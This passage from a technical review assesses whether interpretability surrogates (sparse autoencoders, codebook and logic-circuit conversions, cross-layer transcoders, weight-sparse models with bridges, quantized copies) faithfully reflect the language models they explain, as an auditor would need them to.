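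The researchers repeated the SVD test on larger models, with four layers of four heads, that predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same. Predictions changed more often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help identify the right bracket. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. That head seems to be an induction head, which helps a model copy text it has already seen.

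In a third task, translating simple commands into actions, the gap was small for longer sequences and absent for new combinations of a known verb, so the loss of fidelity depends on how the inputs change. All these models were small. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, using as surrogates SAEs and transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input. These surrogates lost the least faithfulness on text from a different time and more on adversarial text or text from other domains.

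### Features that can only be on or off

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has a strength as well as a meaning. Many features are easy to interpret when strongly active but not when weakly active, and a network could carry information in a feature's exact strength. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried to prevent this by allowing each feature only the values 0 and 1. They did not change the underlying SmolLM2 language models.

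Binary features reconstructed the activations less accurately than continuous ones, and substituting them for the original component made the model worse at predicting the next token. In the 135-million-parameter model, the average binary feature was easier to explain, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers weighted features by how often they were active. Some binary features were active extremely often and made no sense to a reader. The most frequent responded to more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature responded to more than 10%.

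Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations moved into these very frequent features. They do not recommend binary features for most purposes. In one run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features scored higher even after weighting, so the drawback may not apply to every model.

Even a perfect interpretability score can be misleading. One feature with such a score supposedly detected the idea of searching, but it did not respond to some uses of the word "search". The scoring test compared passages that activated the feature with random ones, so it included few near misses. Except among the most readable features, a feature's readability was also almost unrelated to its importance, measured by how much the model's loss rose when the researchers removed it. An auditor who reads only the clearest features could easily miss the ones that produce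 a harmful behavior.

### Networks retrained around a codebook

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, made the activations themselves discrete. At each chosen point in the network, they replaced the activation vector with the sum of the k most similar vectors, or codes, from a learned codebook:

a → Σ c_i, summed over the k codes closest to a in direction

With 10,000 codes and k = 1, the network can pass on only 14 bits at that point, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each. A reader can study each code by collecting the passages that activate it.

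The researchers fine-tuned all the network's weights along with the codebook to compensate for this bottleneck. The table compares three models with codebooks in their attention heads. The state-machine model's task was to continue sequences in which each of 100 states can lead to 10 others.

| Task and measure | No codebook | Codebook, all weights trained | Codebook, original weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
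| Children's stories: next token correct | 59.3% | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| State machine: valid next state | 96.8% | 96.4% | 58.5% |
| Wikipedia text: next token correct | 50.5% | 46.7% | 31.2% |

The middle results look good, although the Wikipedia model, with 410 million parameters, performed only as well as an ordinary model with 160 million. But only the models in the last column keep the original's weights, and they performed badly. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning means "interpreting a new network rather than the original one". Similar accuracy does not make the new network a close copy of the original, as the experiments with distilled students showed.

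The codes controlled the new networks. For the state-machine task, the researchers focused on a version with one active code per codebook in both attention and MLP blocks. It chose a valid next state only 64% of the time. Some of its codes identified particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When the researchers replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow the new state. In the Wikipedia model, activating codes associated with football raised the share of generated passages that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%.

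These interventions are good evidence about the codebook models. A claim about the original model would need an intervention on the original, because a proxy can contain features and circuits that the original lacks, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Programs from a transformer trained to be discrete

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, a network whose weights researchers can turn into a short Python program. It stores each internal value as a separate number instead of mixing many values in one vector. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP combines two numbers into one. Every component starts training by blending many possible inputs, then settles on a single choice as a temperature falls from 10 to 0.1.

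To extract the program, the researchers check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They then use symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to describe each MLP. Working backward from the output, they substitute these descriptions until only the inputs remain. For a network trained to report whether the last two bits differ, the result simplifies to

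y_t = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2x_t x_{t−1}

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They were 98% and 99% accurate on two others, but only 67% accurate on a division task and 2% on a physics task called "magnetic". They also worked on five tasks with continuous values, with small errors.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues then changed the constraints and got different programs for the same task. A network that had to output the larger of two numbers normally calculated x_{t−1} + ReLU(x_t − x_{t−1}). When they removed its MLPs, it learned an attention head that copied the larger number. For a task about a spring, the usual program was

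y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t

When they hid the two previous outputs, the network learned

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}

Using the first formula to replace y_{t−1} gives the second, so the two are equivalent. But they rely on different internal values, and someone who wanted to disable the calculation would have to intervene in different places for each.

The extracted program reflects the constraints as well as the task, so it can't show how an ordinary transformer trained on the same data solves the problem. MIPS, an earlier method, comes closer to describing a particular original model because it takes a trained recurrent network and approximates its internal states with integers. It solved 21 of the 24 whole-number tasks but can't handle the continuous ones.

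### Converting language models into logic

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted two language models, DistilGPT2 and the first six blocks of BERT, into logic circuits. They had fine-tuned each model to classify text, and the main task was to label tweets with one of four emotions. They wanted circuits that people could read and that could replace the networks on fast, low-power hardware.

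The circuit consists of predicates, yes-or-no statements about a token, such as whether a given attention head has selected a token in a certain state. The conversion works from the output down:

1. Discard the training examples that the original network, the teacher, misclassifies.
2. Starting with the last block, sort the teacher's activations into discrete states, 16 for the token that the classifier reads and 64 for the others. Keep only distinctions that the part above uses.
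3. Replace the attention scores with small tables of whole numbers. In "order selection", a head selects every token whose score is close to the highest. In "rule selection", it follows learned if-then rules instead.
4. Fit short if-then rules that determine each token's next state from its current state and the tokens selected for it.
5. Fit whole-number votes that turn the final predicates into a class. The circuit and the teacher's remaining blocks now form a working classifier. Move down one block and repeat from step 2.
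6. Once every block is logic, refit the rules and votes on the states that the complete circuit produces. Until then, each block has learned only from the teacher's states.

A reader can trace any decision of the finished circuit. For example, the circuit labels the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, as sadness. One predicate in its final vote is true because a head selected "exhausted", which shares a code with "feel", "feeling" and "alone", and it adds 75 votes to sadness and subtracts 19 from joy. Another predicate responds to "cry", which shares a code with "bad" and "lack", and it adds 37 votes to sadness and subtracts 50 from joy.

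The table gives results on the test tweets. The circuit results are averages over five runs. The bag of words is a classifier that adds up a weight for each word piece and ignores word order. The researchers trained it on the teacher's labels for the same tweets.

| Model | DistilGPT2: accuracy | DistilGPT2: agreement with teacher | BERT: accuracy | BERT: agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
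| Teacher | 74.7% | – | 80.0% | – |
| Circuit, order selection | 67.7% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| Circuit, rule selection | 56.4% | 58.2% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 68.7% |

The order-selection circuits agree with their teachers about 6 percentage points more often than the bags of words do. Rule selection expresses more of the computation as readable rules, but it does worse than the bags of words, which ignore word order.

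Li, Fan and colleagues say that reading the circuit gives an exact account of every decision it makes. That is an advantage if people use the circuit itself. As a surrogate for DistilGPT2, however, the better circuit agrees with the model on only 71.0% of test tweets, and on 62.3% of tweets from other classification tasks. For BERT, agreement falls from 75.2% to 62.7%. The DistilGPT2 circuit contains about 228,000 literals (predicates or their negations), mostly in its code and score tables, and its final vote uses 2,262 predicates. An auditor can follow one decision, but the circuit is too large for her to check every path by hand, as the pharmacy auditor did with her tree.

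Converting only part of the network preserves more of its behavior. The next table shows agreement with the teacher, averaged over five classification tasks, using order selection.

| Blocks converted, from the top | DistilGPT2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 92% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 86% | 84% |
| 4 | 83% | 79% |
| 5 | 77% | 78% |
| 6 (complete circuit) | 74% | 76% |

DistilGPT2 also keeps its accuracy when only the top block is converted (78.9% compared with 78.8%). But the other five blocks are still ordinary neural network blocks, so the auditor can read only the last step of the computation. She can see which states lead to a class but not how the network produced them.

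Li, Fan and colleagues prove that the complete circuit's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of its blocks and final vote, each measured on the teacher's own states. This limits how much errors can compound across blocks, but the sum can still be large.

### Leaving out the teacher's mistakes

The first step of the conversion, discarding examples that the teacher gets wrong, matters most for an audit. Li, Fan and colleagues argue that a small circuit can make only a limited number of distinctions, so one that has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes uses some of its distinctions on decisions that don't help with new examples. In a single run with DistilGPT2, leaving out the mistakes raised the order-selection circuit's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3% but lowered its agreement with the teacher from 72.0% to 71.0%. Leaving them out makes sense for someone who wants an accurate classifier.

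An auditor may be looking for those mistakes. In the pharmacy case, the same filter would remove every message in which the network wrongly answered an opioid request. The circuit would then have no examples of that behavior to learn from, so the absence of a matching rule would not be evidence that the network is safe.

The published figures show how often the circuits repeat their teachers' mistakes on four of the tasks, which have only two classes. If teacher and circuit are both wrong on such a task, they must have given the same answer. Let e be the teacher's error rate, A the agreement and G the circuit's accuracy. Then

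share of inputs on which both are wrong = (e + A − G) / 2

On SST-2, where the task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the DistilGPT2 teacher is wrong on 11.7% of sentences. The order-selection circuit agrees with the teacher on 80.2% and is right on 77.7%, so both are wrong on 7.1%. The circuit therefore repeats about 61% of the teacher's mistakes and about 83% of its correct answers. Across the four tasks, the DistilGPT2 circuits repeat 54% to 63% of the mistakes and 74% to 83% of the correct answers. Random guessing would repeat half of each.

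The filter is probably not the only cause. Networks tend to make mistakes on difficult inputs, where a surrogate is also more likely to differ from the original. The training data also contain few mistakes to learn from, even without the filter. DistilGPT2 misclassified 225 of its 3,257 training tweets, or 6.9%, but 25% of the test tweets. BERT misclassified only 10 training tweets, so removing them hardly changed the data. An auditor who wants a circuit that reproduces failures should fit it to the original's answers on text outside the original's training set, including the mistakes, and report agreement on known failures separately.

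## Sparse models and replacement models built to explain dense ones

Li, Fan and colleagues replaced every block of a language model with logic circuits, which lost much of the model's behavior. To preserve more of it, researchers can build a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention and replaces only its MLP blocks with readable imitations. They can also train a sparse model alongside an ordinary (dense) one and learn to translate between the two.

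The most useful test of whether either kind of surrogate shares the original model's mechanism is to change something inside the original and check whether it responds as the surrogate predicts. Replacement models predict these responses fairly well one layer ahead, but much less accurately many layers ahead.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE shows a reader what a network represents at one point, but not how an MLP block gets from its input to its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders, which imitate that step:

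z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the input to the MLP block, z is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and ŷ approximates the block's output. The function σ removes weak values. Each feature has a fixed input direction and a fixed output direction, so a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature feeds another.

Networks often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders then show a chain of near-identical features. To shorten these chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic study, used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones:

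a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

The vector x_ℓ holds the original's activations at layer ℓ, E_ℓ turns them into feature strengths a_ℓ, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. D_{k→ℓ} carries the features of layer k into the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_ℓ. Training minimizes

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i)

The first sum is the reconstruction error, where y_ℓ is the true MLP output. The second sum penalizes active features, where D_i collects what feature i writes to every layer. Because tanh levels off at 1, an active feature adds at most λ to the loss, no matter how many layers it writes to.

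Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million.

### Agreement on selected prompts

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by running the 18-layer model with every MLP output replaced by the reconstruction from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

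The researchers drew these prompts at random from a public text collection, then kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removed easy tokens, on which agreement would have been higher, so the 50% figure probably understates agreement on ordinary text. Because they kept only correct predictions, the figure doesn't measure whether the replacement model repeats the original's mistakes.

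Errors build up as the replacement model runs. Each layer receives inputs altered by earlier reconstruction errors, and the CLT was never trained on such inputs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports the same pattern in image models. Performance stayed close to the original's when the researchers replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers for every part of the image.

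### Exact outputs on a single prompt

Since the full replacement model is a poor copy, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it normalizes its activations. Hold both fixed.
2. At each layer and token, calculate the error y − ŷ between the MLP's output and the CLT's reconstruction.
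3. Add this error back as a constant whenever the replacement model runs on the prompt.

The local model now gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence that the transcoder is good. The outputs would match with any transcoder, even one with no active features, because the error terms would then supply the entire MLP output.

Error terms guarantee that a corrected transcoder matches the original MLP only at the input where they were computed. Suppose an MLP computes x² + 1 and its transcoder has learned 3x − 1. At x = 3, the MLP gives 10 and the transcoder gives 8, so adding an error term of 2 makes them match. If someone then raises x to 4 and the error term stays at 2, the MLP gives 17 but the corrected transcoder gives 13. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

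An attribution graph drawn from the local model shows how features active on the prompt contribute to each other and to the output. Because attention is fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to particular tokens. In one case, Haiku had to pick the year World War II ended from three options. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature on the tokens after that option, but not to whatever had identified 1945 as correct.

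The graph also includes error terms, as nodes with no explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Unusual inputs are hard for a CLT to reconstruct, so the attacks an auditor most wants to understand may produce the least readable graphs.

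Some replacement models score far above 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 98.7% agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B, using a separate transcoder for each layer. They tested 50 prompts for each of three steps in managing an assistant's memory: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. Every prompt ended partway through a fixed answer format, and they compared only the next token. The format allowed four answers for the second step. Three larger Qwen models scored between 97.3% and 98.7%.

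Agreement on 98.7% of 150 prompts means two mismatches, so the true disagreement rate on such prompts could be as high as about 4% at 95% confidence. Mao and colleagues also don't make clear whether the model they tested kept the error terms; if it did, near-perfect agreement would be automatic. They found no circuit for extracting facts in this model, and they conclude from the high agreement that poor transcoders aren't the reason. That conclusion is too strong, because a transcoder can reproduce the original model's next token without dividing the computation as the original does.

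### Perturbing the original and the replacement

Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how similarly the two models respond to perturbations, and measure it in two ways.

First, they checked whether attribution graphs predicted the effects of ablation in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the activation of every later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so a graph is a fairly good guide to which effects will be large. The test ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and a rank correlation does not show whether the predicted sizes were right.

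Second, they made the same change in the original and in the local replacement model, then compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded over later layers, where the direction of the effect became gradually less accurate and its size could be very wrong. They froze attention in both models, so the test could not detect differences that arise when a perturbation changes the original's attention patterns.

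CLTs with more features matched the original's next token more often, but the largest were slightly less faithful to the direction of these shifts and less faithful to their size. Raising a replacement model's agreement rate may therefore make it a worse guide to the effects of interventions.

### How a readable surrogate can invent its own mechanism

A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, gives a simple case in which a transcoder can compute a function differently from the network it imitates. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of x exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If one value of x recurs in the training data, a transcoder can devote a feature to that value alone. The output is still correct, but the transcoder contains a memorized answer that the network never used.

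The training penalty can also make CLTs diverge from the original model. Suppose that in the original, feature A in an early layer activates feature B in a later one, and B produces the output. The penalty is up to 2λ if the CLT represents both steps, but at most λ if A writes B's output directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this effect in a small logic network with a known circuit, where the CLTs rewrote multi-step computations as sums of one-step computations. An auditor reading the resulting graph might not see B, even though B could be the best place to block a harmful behavior.

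Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible example in their 18-layer model. When the model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The CLT's graph reduced the path to features in layer 1 and omitted the reinforcement. If the original model works as the first graph shows, the CLT's graph misrepresents it.

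In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) turn this into the general objection that if researchers judge a CLT only by its outputs, its readable parts may not correspond to any part of the original model.

The best reply is that researchers can test an explanation on the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the attribution graph shows a "Texas" feature becoming active as an intermediate step. Anthropic's researchers suppressed that feature in Haiku and activated a "California" feature instead, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This answer came from Haiku, not the CLT, so it could have contradicted the graph. An inaccurate surrogate will tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original.

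Šekrst and Geld accept that this reduces the problem without removing it, because the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues describe other reasons for caution. If the graph shows that feature A directly excites feature B, and attention is frozen, then the drop in B when A is suppressed follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Only the indirect effects, such as B's effect on a third feature and then on the answer, really test the graph. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their normal strength. They usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

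The Sacramento result is therefore good evidence that Haiku uses something like "Texas" to reach its answer, but it does not show that Haiku has no other way to reach "Austin". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels, from the feature being present in the activations to the feature explaining the computation. Claims at the higher levels require an intervention and a measured change in behavior, so a high agreement rate is not enough to support them.

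### Which transcoder features correspond to neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for neurons in the original models that transcoder features might correspond to. They examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In late layers, neuron features were a minority of features but accounted for more than half of feature activations.

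The comparison of mechanisms used the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. In a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The features that copied single neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features scored about 0.05, so nearly all the transcoder's resemblance to the MLP on this test came from the features that copied neurons.

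The remaining features also depended heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other, and about half of these were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features had stayed close to their random starting directions.

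They then built an alternative replacement model from the MLP's own neurons. At each token, it kept only the most active neurons and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's (lower KL divergence). Evidently, some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

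Transcoders still have advantages. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. It is unclear whether the original model uses these features. An auditor who finds a worrying feature in a transcoder should at least train a second one from different random weights and check whether the feature reappears.

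This study measured responses only to very small changes and looked mainly at per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary check of two CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, which may be another sign of unfaithful shortcuts. One possible remedy, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. That would reward the right response to small changes, but the response to larger interventions would still need testing.

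### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues avoided transcoders by training a network whose own neurons and connections are readable. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily share a concept with many others.

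To find a circuit, they gave each node (a neuron or a single channel in the network) an on-off switch. They used an optimizer to search for the smallest set of nodes that still performed a task well, with every other node frozen at its average value. They did this for 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing Python code. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code about equally well. The quotation-mark circuit described earlier has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

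These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to be as efficient, so people will keep using dense models. A sparse model is therefore useful to an auditor only if findings about it transfer to a dense one.

One finding about a sparse model did transfer to dense models. The sparse model had to close a list with one bracket if the list was flat and two if it was nested. Its circuit detected opening brackets, averaged the signal over all the preceding text, and treated a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average. As they predicted, the complete sparse model closed long nested lists with a single bracket. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

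The researchers confirmed the weakness directly by running the attack on the dense models, so they didn't need to assume that the sparse and dense models were alike inside. But the attack's success doesn't prove that the dense models also average over brackets, because a different method of counting could fail on long lists too.

### Bridges between sparse and dense models

A sparse model trained separately may solve a task in its own way. Bridges are meant to prevent this. Gao and colleagues trained the bridges together with the sparse model, to match a finished dense model. Each bridge has an encoder f, from dense activations d to sparse ones s, and a decoder g for the way back. One part of the loss measures translation errors:

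Σ_i [ NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i) ]

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target, and i indexes the bridges. Two further parts of the loss use hybrid runs, in which one model processes the text up to a bridge and the other finishes. The dense model starts in one kind of run and the sparse model in the other. Training lowers the KL divergence between each hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. Each run switches models only once, although a network with L blocks could switch in 2^L combinations.

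If the bridges work, a researcher can find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this twice on a four-layer dense model, each time hand-picking a channel that seemed important and easy to interpret.

In the first experiment, the channel encoded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. The researchers gave the model a prompt with a double-quoted string and moved the channel toward its value for a single-quoted one. When they translated this change to the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose sharply.

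In the second case, the channel was strongly negative on lines of code that should end in a colon, such as "while True". The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Moving the channel toward its "while True" value made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than with the quotation marks.

As in the Dallas experiment, the researchers measured the effect in the original model. They showed that two directions in the dense model's activations influence its output roughly as their labels suggest. But the hybrid runs had already trained the sparse model and the bridges to produce activations the dense model could use, so some success was to be expected. Neither experiment shows that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps as the sparse one, and two hand-picked channels can't show how often a translated change will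 work.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving refusal or deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

### When the pruned circuit misdescribes the sparse model

A later replication of Gao and colleagues' work raised doubts about the circuits. It used sparse models trained on simple stories and three language tasks. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked readable. The replication then tested whether these circuits described what the complete sparse model was doing.

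One test used a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model continues an opening such as "when Rita went out," with "she", or with "he" if the name is a man's. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the normal version needed about 10 nodes. Optimizing which nodes to switch off can evidently produce a behavior that the complete model doesn't have.

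Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", which should continue with "him". The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so two rules gave the right pronoun on all of them. One matches the first person's gender, and the other chooses the opposite of the second person's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender.

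The complete sparse model chose the right pronoun for 89% of mixed pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Pruning it 100 times from different random starts produced 77 circuits that did well on mixed pairs. Many of these almost always chose the wrong pronoun for same-gender pairs. They fit the test data and were small enough to read, but they described the wrong rule.

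Individual parts also changed function. In the complete model, one attention head attended mainly to the name. In the pruned circuit for the pronoun task, it spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because it had kept only nodes that respond to names, a restriction the complete model doesn't have. Another node responded to men's names in the complete model and to women's names in the circuit.

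The replication's author concludes that these results show a flaw in the pruning method, not in sparse training. The author also set unwanted nodes to zero, whereas the original method set them to their average. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but the author concedes that using averages might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Holding the model's normalization factors fixed during pruning made circuits generalize better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it isn't a reliable fix.

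Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that their circuits were not fully faithful. Under a stricter standard, researchers should be able to swap two activations that supposedly mean the same thing, or set a supposedly irrelevant node to any value it normally takes, without changing the model's behavior. Their circuits did not consistently pass the first test, and early results suggested that the second was much harder to pass than a test that freezes nodes at their average. Researchers could also switch off random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to make it harder for a circuit to depend on one convenient combination.

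### A chain with two inferences

An auditor who uses a pruned circuit to explain a dense model makes two inferences, from the circuit to the sparse model and from the sparse model to the dense one. Each inference needs its own preservation premise. Even with a perfect bridge between the models, the explanation would fail if the circuit described the wrong rule, as in the pronoun task. It would also fail if the circuit perfectly described the sparse model but the dense model computed the behavior differently.

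Suppose a researcher tests 100 interventions. The circuit correctly predicts the sparse model's response to 90 of them, and the sparse model's response matches the dense model's in 90. The circuit is then guaranteed to be right about the dense model in at least 80 cases, but not more, because the 10 failures at each step may fall on different interventions. If each step succeeded 70 times, the guaranteed minimum would be 40. She also has to use the same interventions at both steps. Good results for quotation marks at one step and brackets at the other don't support a conclusion about how the dense model does either task.

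For the long-list attack, researchers checked both steps for one prediction. They derived it from the circuit, and both the complete sparse model and the dense models failed as predicted. In the pronoun task, comparing the circuit with the complete sparse model on same-gender names was enough to expose the error before anyone used a dense model.

Attribution graphs have a similar structure. Researchers usually read a pruned graph of a local replacement model, which stands in for the original. With Ameisen and colleagues' usual settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behavior by about 20%. The pruned graph therefore omits some of the replacement model's computation, and the replacement model may itself differ from the original. When the auditor can intervene on the original, she can test the graph's final prediction there without relying on either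 approximation, but only for the interventions she tries.

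## What quantization changes inside a model

Researchers have usually interpreted the full-precision version of a language model, even when people run a quantized copy. Every neuron, head and layer in the copy has an exact counterpart in the original, but how well the interpretation carries over depends partly on the number of bits. At 8 bits, it mostly carries over. At 4 bits, published results range from nearly unchanged internals to the loss of most features, depending on how engineers round the weights and what researchers measure. At 2 bits, common methods usually produce a model that no longer computes in the same way.

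### How rounding works

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It divides each weight w by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. Multiplying by s again gives the approximate weight:

ŵ = s · clip( round(w/s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1 )

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, and clip keeps the whole number within the range that b bits can hold. The maximum is over all weights that share a scale, such as the incoming weights of one neuron. With 4 bits, the largest whole number is 7, so if a neuron's largest weight is 0.70, the scale is 0.10.

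| Weight | Weight divided by 0.10 | Stored number | 4-bit value | 8-bit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.320 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.138 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.039 |

If all four inputs equal 1, the neuron's sum falls from 0.56 to 0.50 at 4 bits. A signal that reaches the neuron only through the last weight disappears. One large weight can also reduce the precision of the others. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three would round to zero.

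Some methods correct for rounding error. In the example, rounding 0.14 up to 0.20 would bring the sum to 0.60, which is closer to 0.56, even though 0.20 is a worse approximation of that weight. GPTQ similarly uses sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original. AWQ uses activation statistics to identify the most important weights, and NF4 is a 4-bit format designed for weights that follow a bell curve (Bhandari and Wade, 2026, *Steering Under Compression*). The choice of method matters most at low precision. *LogbQuant* (2026) compares evenly spaced values with logarithmically spaced ones. Both nearly matched the original models at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the evenly spaced version did little better than random guessing on benchmarks, while the logarithmic version lost less accuracy.

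All these methods round a finished network. Quantization-aware training instead includes the rounding during training, so the weights adapt to it. This produces a different network, as with the codebook models described earlier.

### Reading two models with one sparse autoencoder

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether individual features survive round-to-nearest quantization. He ran the full-precision model and a quantized copy on the same tokens and read both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE. For each feature, he then calculated the correlation between its strength x_t in the original and y_t in the copy across all tokens t:

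c = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_t − x̄)² · Σ (y_t − ȳ)² )

Duan said a feature "survived" if its correlation exceeded 0.9, and called it "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9 and "damaged" below 0.5. The table shows these results for Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, alongside the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Model and bits | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
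|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| Gemma, 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| Gemma, 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| Gemma, 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| Gemma, 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |
| Pythia, 8 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% | +1.0% |
| Pythia, 6 | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% | +14.7% |
| Pythia, 4 | 14.5% | 47.8% | 37.7% | +371.1% |

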